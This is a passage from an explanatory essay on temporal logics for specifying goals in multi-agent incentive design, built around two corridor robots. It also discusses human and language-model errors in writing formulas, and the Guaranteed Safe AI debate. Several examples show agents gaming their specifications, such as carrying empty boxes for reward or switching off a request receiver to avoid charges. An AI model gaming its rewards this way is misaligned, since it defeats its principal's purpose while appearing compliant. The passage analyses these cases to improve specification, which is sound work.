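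In the version of the corridor where the first robot to deliver locks the other out, robot 2 can still deliver from every state except D₁, so the other three states get the label. The labels remain correct under any tax, since a tax does not change which moves exist, but they may become wrong if the owner installs a gate or forbids an action. They also record only what the rules allow. Agents that lose by stopping may be able to stop in every state but never do so on any equilibrium run.

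### What a group can bring about

An outcome may be possible only if all the agents cooperate. From every state of the ordinary corridor, some run contains a delivery by robot 1, so E F d₁ is true. But robot 1 cannot guarantee a delivery on its own, so the alternating-time temporal logic (ATL*) formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F d₁ is false.

LTL cannot express whether an agent can guarantee an outcome, because that depends on more than which runs are possible. Suppose a switch determines in each round whether robot 1 delivers. The ATL* formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F d₁, which means that robot 1 can ensure it eventually delivers, is true if robot 1 controls the switch and false if robot 2 does. The possible sequences of states are the same in both cases, so no LTL formula distinguishes them.

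In August 2026 Najib extended ATL* with guarantees about average payoffs. In his example, two robots carry large pallets from two loading bays, and both must choose the same bay to complete a delivery. Each delivery earns 4 for the production line that its bay serves. Other traffic may block the aisle, but not twice in a row, and each blockage lowers each line's payoff by 1. The robots' goal is to serve both bays infinitely often. If traffic blocks the aisle whenever possible and the robots alternate between bays, a full cycle takes six steps and earns each line 4 − 2 = 2, an average of ⅓ per step. This is the highest average that the robots can guarantee to both lines.

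The new operator requires a single strategy to achieve both the temporal goal and the payoff, so checking each separately is not enough. In another of Najib's examples, an agent chooses once between a safe state worth 0 per round and an unsafe state worth 1 per round. The agent can guarantee either safety or an average payoff of 1, but not both.

Checking these formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete when each guarantee concerns a single payoff, the same as for ATL* without payoffs. With several payoffs, the result still holds if strategies have finite memory, but nobody knows whether the problem is decidable for unlimited memory. The thresholds must be fixed numbers, so the logic cannot directly express that a group could do better than it does under its current strategies, a comparison needed to define the core when agents maximise average payoffs.

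### Secrecy

Suppose robot 1 sometimes carries an urgent parcel, which we mark with the label h. A rival firm can see the deliveries but not the parcels, and the owner does not want it to find out which parcels are urgent. The rival knows that a parcel is urgent if h is true on every possible run that looks the same to it. The owner therefore needs every run with an urgent parcel to look the same to the rival as some run without one. This objective breaks the first rule, because removing the runs without urgent parcels from the possible runs would let the rival know that a parcel is urgent.

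HyperLTL adds quantifiers over runs to LTL. It can express a version of this goal as

∀π ∃π′ G(¬h_π′ ∧ (d₁_π ↔ d₁_π′) ∧ (d₂_π ↔ d₂_π′)),

where d₁_π means that robot 1 delivers on run π. For every run π, some run π′ has the same deliveries and no urgent parcel. Goals that relate several runs in this way are called hyperproperties. CTL* cannot express such goals in general, even though it also quantifies over runs, as *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) points out. Each new quantifier in CTL* replaces the run under discussion, so a formula cannot compare two runs side by side.

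Logics of knowledge instead use an operator for "the agent knows that φ". According to Finkbeiner, HyperLTL and temporal logic with this operator can each express goals that the other cannot. A stronger logic that also quantifies over propositions can express the goals of both, and algorithms can still check its formulas on a finite system.

Secrecy also matters when designing incentives. When agents put their own goals ahead of costs, taxes can remove equilibria of the cost-free game but cannot add new ones. An LTL formula that held on all of that game's equilibrium runs therefore still holds on all equilibrium runs under any tax, but a tax may reveal a secret. For example, if a tax stops all ordinary deliveries in the early morning, a rival who understands the robots' incentives can infer that any early delivery is urgent.

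### Equal treatment

One way to define equal treatment is that swapping the two robots in any possible run gives another possible run. Compare two sets of runs:

| Possible runs | Equal treatment? |
|---|---|
| Robot 1 makes every delivery; robot 2 makes every delivery | yes |
| Robot 1 makes every delivery | no |

The second set is part of the first. Any LTL formula that holds on both runs in the first set therefore holds on the only run in the second, so no formula accepts the first set and rejects the second. HyperLTL can express the goal:

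∀π ∃π′ G((d₁_π ↔ d₂_π′) ∧ (d₂_π ↔ d₁_π′) ∧ (c_π ↔ c_π′)).

LTL can still require the robots to share the corridor within each run, with the formula G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂. Neither sharing nor equal treatment implies the other. The first set treats the robots equally, although they don't share the corridor in either run. If a system's only run has the robots taking turns, starting with robot 1, they share the corridor but are not treated equally.

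Treating the robots equally in deliveries does not guarantee them equal payoffs either. Under the reward scheme that pays robot 1 for robot 2's deliveries, swapping the robots in any equilibrium run gives another equilibrium run. However, only robot 1 is guaranteed an average payoff of 1.

Consistency is a different comparison, which requires the same requests to lead to the same deliveries on every run. It breaks the second rule because a system that always admits robot 1 after a certain request is consistent, and so is one that always admits robot 2, but a system that may admit either robot is not.

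Checking consistency takes less computation than checking equal treatment because consistency is a condition on all pairs of runs. An algorithm can run two copies of the system side by side, which turns the corridor's four states into sixteen pairs, and check an ordinary LTL formula on the combination. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) notes that this has the same worst-case complexity as checking LTL. Equal treatment and secrecy have the form "for every run there is some run". Two copies do not help here, because removing runs can break an objective of this form but cannot break a condition on all pairs. For a fixed formula of this form, the check is PSPACE-complete in the size of the system, and each further alternation between "every" and "some" adds another exponential. No algorithm can decide for every formula of this form whether any set of runs satisfies it, so a principal may not be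 able to tell whether its objectives are contradictory.

These results cover all the runs of a system, not just its equilibrium runs.

### Which behaviour can goals produce in equilibrium?

A designer who can choose the agents' goals may not need a formula that expresses the desired behaviour. Gutierrez and colleagues study this possibility in iterated Boolean games. They say that a fragment of LTL expresses a set of runs in equilibrium if some game with goals in that fragment has exactly those runs as its equilibrium runs.

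In one example, two friends go to either the ballet or the disco every weekend. The first wants them always to choose the same place. The second wants to join the first at the ballet at least once, and to be at the disco at least once while the first is at the ballet. In equilibrium they always go to the same place, and they go to the ballet at most once. If they were going to the ballet twice, the second friend could meet both goals by going along the first time and going to the disco the second time.

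Both goals use only "always" and "eventually". These two operators cannot express "at most once", because no formula built from them can distinguish one weekend at the ballet from two in a row. Adding "until" does not help, since formulas without "next" still cannot express the difference. Agents whose goals use only "always" and "eventually" can therefore have equilibria that follow a pattern these operators cannot describe.

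In another game, the agents' goals do not use "next", yet the variable p alternates between true and false in every equilibrium. Agent 1 controls p, and agent 2 succeeds if p ever keeps the same value for two consecutive rounds. Agent 2 can make this repetition expressible without "next" by changing its own variable between the two rounds. Agent 1 wants p to be true at the start and agent 2 to fail, so it alternates p. However, no game whose goals lack "next" has exactly the runs satisfying X p as its equilibrium runs.

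For full LTL, this advantage disappears. With at least two variables, LTL goals can produce exactly the sets of equilibrium runs that LTL formulas can describe. LTL cannot describe "p at every second step", because that involves counting, so LTL goals never produce exactly that set. But a designer rarely needs an exact match. For example, LTL can describe strict alternation starting with p, which is enough to make p true at every second step. If the designer can add variables that are not part of the specification, such as a clock, LTL goals can produce every set of runs that a finite automaton can recognise.

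How the designer divides the task between agents also matters. Suppose two hunters must catch a rabbit in the dark. One has a torch, the other has a gun, and they must use them for the first time at the same moment. If the first hunter wants to light the torch eventually and the second wants to fire whenever, and only when, the torch is lit, they succeed in every equilibrium. If both hunters have both goals, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever acts, because neither can succeed by changing strategy alone. A principal who can only tax the agents cannot divide goals between them in this way.

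### When a larger game is enough

The table separates goals that LTL can express in a suitably enlarged game from those that need something else.

| Goal | What the principal can add to the game | Is LTL then enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty at every second step | a clock | yes |
| Same requests, same deliveries | a second copy of the system | yes |
| The robots can always still stop | labels for states where they can | yes, once another method has found the labels |
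| Robot 1 can guarantee a delivery | labels for states where it can | yes, once another method has found the labels |
| Robot 1 delivers at least half the time | no finite addition works | no, the goal needs a payoff threshold |
| Equal treatment | more copies do not help | no, the goal needs HyperLTL |

A principal can add a clock or a second copy without analysing the game. If LTL can express an objective only with added labels, that is a weaker success for LTL, because finding the labels may be the hard part. In the extreme case, one could check equal treatment with HyperLTL, label the starting state "fair" if the check passes, and then write the LTL formula "fair".

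### How often do these limits matter?

Defenders of LTL usually argue that most practical requirements are well within what it can express. Wolper himself listed mutual exclusion, termination and the guarantee that a program eventually reaches a given point among the properties it can express. In the best-known survey, *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected more than 500 specifications and found that about nine in ten fitted a small set of patterns that LTL can express, such as "this never happens" and "this always leads to that".

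This is good evidence that LTL suits the requirements engineers write for verification tools, but weaker evidence about what principals want, because people seldom write down requirements that their tools cannot check. The surveyed specifications also came mainly from hardware and software, where components have no interests of their own. Equal treatment and secrecy are likely to matter more when the agents belong to competing firms. LTL is enough for the owner of the corridor, who wants no jams and regular deliveries by both robots.

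## Why can a formula hold while the principal's purpose fails?

Even when LTL can express what a principal wants, the formula the principal writes may also hold on runs the principal would reject. Ordinary program verification has this problem too, but a self-interested agent, unlike a program, will search for such runs if they cost it less.

### When a label is wrong

Suppose the owner of the corridor records a delivery, d₁, whenever a sensor at the far end detects robot 1. The robot earns 1 for each recorded delivery, and loading a parcel costs it 0.2, so it makes 0.8 per trip with a full box and 1 with an empty one. If both robots carry empty boxes and take turns, the run satisfies G ¬c ∧ G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂, but no parcel arrives. The formula's truth depends only on the labels, so rewriting it can't help. The owner has to change what makes the label true, for example by weighing each box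 or asking the recipient to confirm the delivery.

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) describes an expense process in which a traveller submits a claim and classifies the trip as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing trips, while a manager decides on internal ones. The handler aims to approve every well-documented claim, so a traveller with good documents does best to choose "customer-facing", even if the trip was internal. The run then goes from submission to classification, document check and approval, and it satisfies all eighteen formulas that specify the process. As De Giacomo and colleagues point out, the process cannot verify the classification. One of the formulas requires every claim classified as internal to go to the manager, and it holds on this run only because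 the traveller did not classify the trip as internal.

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A formula of the form G(p → q) holds vacuously when p never happens. This matters when the principal wants p to happen. Suppose the owner wants the robots to answer every customer request, r, and writes G(r → F(d₁ ∨ d₂)), but also charges them for every round in which a request is waiting. The robots can avoid the charge by switching off the receiver. No request ever comes in, and the formula holds. The similar goal G(c → F(d₁ ∨ d₂)) also holds vacuously if the robots never jam, but the owner doesn't want them to jam and so has no complaint.

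The standard remedy is a vacuity check, which Beer, Ben-David and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). It replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and tests whether the result still holds. Replacing F(d₁ ∨ d₂) with a contradiction turns the owner's formula into G ¬r. If G ¬r also holds, the original formula is true whether or not any deliveries occur. Beer and colleagues reported that at IBM about a fifth of formulas passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

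Before the owner introduces the charge, some equilibrium runs may contain requests, so the check finds nothing wrong. The charge may then remove those runs. The owner should therefore repeat the check under the chosen scheme by testing whether F r holds on some equilibrium run, which is an ordinary E-Nash question. The owner also has to check that an equilibrium exists, which is a separate question.

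### Missing deadlines and missing clauses

The operator F sets no deadline, and incentives based on long-run averages don't add one. When the robots maximise their average payoff, the reward to robot 1 for robot 2's deliveries ensures that every equilibrium run satisfies G F(d₁ ∨ d₂). But for any k, some equilibrium run has both robots waiting for the first k rounds.

*From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2009) adds a "prompt" version of "eventually", written F_p. A set of runs satisfies a formula with F_p if a single number k works as the deadline on all of them. The equilibrium runs in the example do not satisfy G F_p(d₁ ∨ d₂), since no k covers them all. But any single looping run that satisfies G F(d₁ ∨ d₂) also satisfies the prompt version, because the wait for a delivery cannot exceed the length of the opening stretch plus the loop. The prompt operator therefore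 helps a principal who needs a good result in every equilibrium, but not one who only checks a recommended equilibrium. Even when it helps, k might be very large, so an explicit deadline is better if the principal knows how long it can wait.

A formula may also leave out something the principal cares about. Suppose each robot puts deliveries first and pays 1 for energy whenever it goes. A robot that delivers once every n rounds achieves its goal at an average cost of 1/n. Unless the other robot threatens to retaliate, it can always save money by delivering less often. The owner's formula G ¬c ∧ G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ still holds for every n, even as parcels pile up. If the owner requires each robot to deliver at least once every ten rounds and penalises failure heavily enough, the robots have a reason to deliver once every ten rounds, but no more often.

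No automatic check can find a requirement that the principal has not written down. But the principal can compute the equilibrium runs with the lowest cost to the agents and inspect them, since the incentives push the agents towards those runs.

### How people misread temporal logic

Sometimes the principal knows what it wants but writes a formula that means something else. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of mistake in four rounds in *Little Tricky Logic*. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another, and the researchers used these questions to design the later surveys. Participants in those surveys decided whether a run satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and translated English into formulas. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

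Writing formulas was the hardest task. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found many errors even among people at a research symposium on temporal logic. The table gives the share of written formulas that were wrong.

| Group | Participants | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| First study: logic students | 57 | 47% |
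| First study: researchers who knew LTL | 29 | 28% |
| First study: logic students, thinking aloud | 11 | 47% |
| Follow-up: students of AI planning, two years | 22 and 18 | 21% and 25% |
| Follow-up: symposium group | 24 | 34% |
| Follow-up: engineering students, before and after a lecture | 31 and 24 | 66% and 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so the rows are not a ranking. The AI planning students and the symposium group also had to write formulas for finite runs, and many in the symposium group had only fifteen minutes. In the first study, people did better at translating formulas into English, with error rates of 15 to 24%.

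The most common mistake people made when writing formulas in the first study was leaving out "always". In the corridor, that would mean writing ¬c instead of G ¬c. Since every run starts in s₀, which has no label, ¬c is true of every run. A checking tool would report that the goal holds in every equilibrium even without a tax, and the owner might believe it.

Many participants also mistakenly wrote F(r ∧ X G ¬r) for "the red light is on in exactly one state". This formula requires the light to be on at some point and never again afterwards, but it allows any number of earlier flashes. A correct formula, (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), also requires the light to be off beforehand. Fourteen people in the follow-up made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

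Half of the 57 students, and nine of the eleven who thought aloud, also misread "x until y" as allowing y never to happen. The researchers themselves mistakenly describe G(r) U (¬r), a common wrong answer, as impossible to satisfy, but it is true whenever the light is off at the start.

These questions were all short, and participants had no tools to test their answers. Tools might catch some errors, but Greenman and colleagues warn that a formula can pass vacuity checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

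### Can language models write the formulas?

A principal might ask a language model to translate its wishes from English into a temporal logic formula. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,475 randomly generated formulas, each with four English versions, one literal and three paraphrased by language models. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. They also tested the models on the 43 templates of an earlier benchmark, *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025). The table shows the results when the prompt included a few worked examples.

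| Model | Random formulas | Earlier templates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% | 69.1% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas and their automata grew larger, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. When the researchers rephrased the requirements as instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions, the best model's score dropped to 48.4%, partly because it also had to work out which label each phrase referred to.

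These scores probably understate how well a model would do on the corridor, whose owner needs short and familiar formulas. The random formulas in the test have up to 80 symbols and nine layers of temporal operators. Newer models have also come out since the test. The paraphrases were often faulty. The researchers inspected those that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points.

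Earlier models did far worse. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly on sentences from the study by Greenman and colleagues. On average, only 24% of the translations were equivalent to the correct formula. The best models exceeded 61% when they had to build the formula as Python code. The main errors were misplaced or wrongly nested temporal operators, and models sometimes confused F with G.

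The later steps are much more reliable. For the robot instructions that the model translated correctly and the software supported, Bayat and colleagues obtained a working controller in 97% of cases, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas. But a mistranslated formula goes through the same steps and may produce a controller that provably does the wrong thing. Their system therefore uses fixed rules to translate each formula back into English for the user to confirm.

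### Showing the author sample runs

Reading a formula back in English may not be enough for a user who misunderstands "until". Another option is to show the user some runs and ask which are acceptable. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents a tool called PICK that does this. It starts with several candidate formulas and looks for runs that satisfy some of them but not others. Suppose the candidates for "no jams" are ¬c, F G ¬c and G ¬c. The run with one jam followed by turn-taking satisfies the first two but not G ¬c. If the owner rejects this run, both wrong candidates get a vote against them, and PICK removes a candidate after two such votes. If no candidate survives, the user learns that the description was unclear or the model never produced the right formula.

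Prasad and colleagues tried this on three problems from the studies of misreading. People with essentially no knowledge of LTL arrived at the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in the earlier studies. The comparison favors PICK, because its users chose among three to nine candidates that always included the right one, whereas the trained participants had to write a formula from scratch. The gain was clear on only one problem, the one about a light that is on exactly once. Still, the novices never had to read a formula, and they typically judged only 8 to 13 runs per problem.

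*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, ARTEMIS, that reduces the number of runs a user has to judge by picking runs that split the remaining candidates roughly in half. With 16 candidates, about four answers are enough, while an older method that compares candidates in pairs could need fifteen. The language model first translates the requirement into a restricted form of English with a fixed logical meaning, which exposes ambiguities. In a requirement about an aircraft exceeding its sensor limits, for example, the user has to choose between "upon", which covers only the first time the limit is exceeded, and "whenever", which covers every time. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods.

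Sample runs can only separate the candidate formulas that somebody has thought of. If G ¬c ("there is never a jam") separates the good runs from the bad in a finite sample, so does "no jam in the first k rounds" for a large enough k. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) studies when examples can single out one formula from all others. It finds that patterns representing families of finite runs can sometimes do this where ordinary finite examples cannot.

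### When requirements conflict

A principal may also have several goals that no strategy can achieve together. Standard synthesis then reports failure and returns nothing. Cao and colleagues instead give each goal a value and look for the best achievable result, which they define in two ways:

- The guarantee value of a strategy is the total value of the goals that it achieves whatever the environment does.
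- The observed value is the lowest total value of achieved goals on any run that the strategy allows.

In one example, a robot should visit five rooms, each worth the same. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment sets a switch that sends the robot either to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5. The path to Room 1 has the higher guarantee value, because the robot can't guarantee visiting any particular room on the other path. The path with the switch has the higher observed value, because it always leads to two rooms. An incremental version also adapts when the environment behaves favorably. If the robot reaches Room 2 and can now guarantee visiting both Room 4 and Room 5, it goes there instead of to Room 3, for a total of three rooms. Finding an optimal strategy of either kind is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTLf synthesis.

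The same distinction is useful for incentives. Suppose the robots put their deliveries first and the owner charges them for each jam. The owner wants jams to eventually stop and both robots to keep delivering, and values these two goals equally.

| Equilibrium run under the charge | F G ¬c | G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | achieved | achieved |
| One jam, then only robot 2 delivers | achieved | missed |
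| Jam, d₁, d₂, repeated | missed | achieved |

The charge has a guarantee value of 0 because it guarantees neither goal, but its observed value is 1 because every equilibrium run achieves at least one of them. Without the charge, the observed value is 0, because the robots may jam forever. An owner who looked only at guarantees would see no benefit in the charge.

Adding up values can also defeat the principal's purpose. If safety is worth 0.5 and three conveniences are worth 0.2 each, the highest-scoring strategy may sacrifice safety for all three conveniences, which total 0.6. A principal can avoid this by requiring safety in every case and maximising only the value of the other goals.

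If agents cannot guarantee even a single goal, they can still use what De Giacomo and colleagues call best-effort strategies. A choice of strategies is best-effort if no alternative succeeds in all the same circumstances and at least one more.

### Can anyone specify "avoid harm"?

A jam is easy to define, but principals also have broader aims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems safety guarantees by combining three components. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does. Incentive synthesis has the same structure on a small scale, with the game as the world model and the formula as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept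 that specifications are hard to write, but argue that nobody has to formalise all human values, because a specification can cover one kind of hazard and err on the side of caution.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) formally defines harm. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level and an alternative action would have led to a better one. LTL can't express this definition, because the definition compares what happened with something that did not happen. It also needs a causal model, a measure of how good each outcome is, and a default. Suppose robot 2 goes first and robot 1 delivers a round later. Whether this harms robot 1 depends on whether the default is immediate delivery or a fair turn, and logic alone can't settle which default to use.

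Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof applies to a model and not to the world, and that models of people and other complex physical systems are too incomplete to support strong guarantees. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in part that the approach can be useful in limited domains without a complete model of the world or of human values (*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025).

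The research on LTL mostly supports the critics on broad aims. If researchers get more than a quarter of formulas about three coloured lights wrong, a long specification of harm will very likely contain mistakes. The empty boxes and the misclassified expenses illustrate Dickson's objection, since every formula holds and the purpose fails because of what the labels leave out. This does not show that harm is impossible to specify, and better tools may reduce mistakes. The proposal looks much stronger for narrow aims. The owner of a corridor can check a short formula against sample runs and test whether the jam sensor works.
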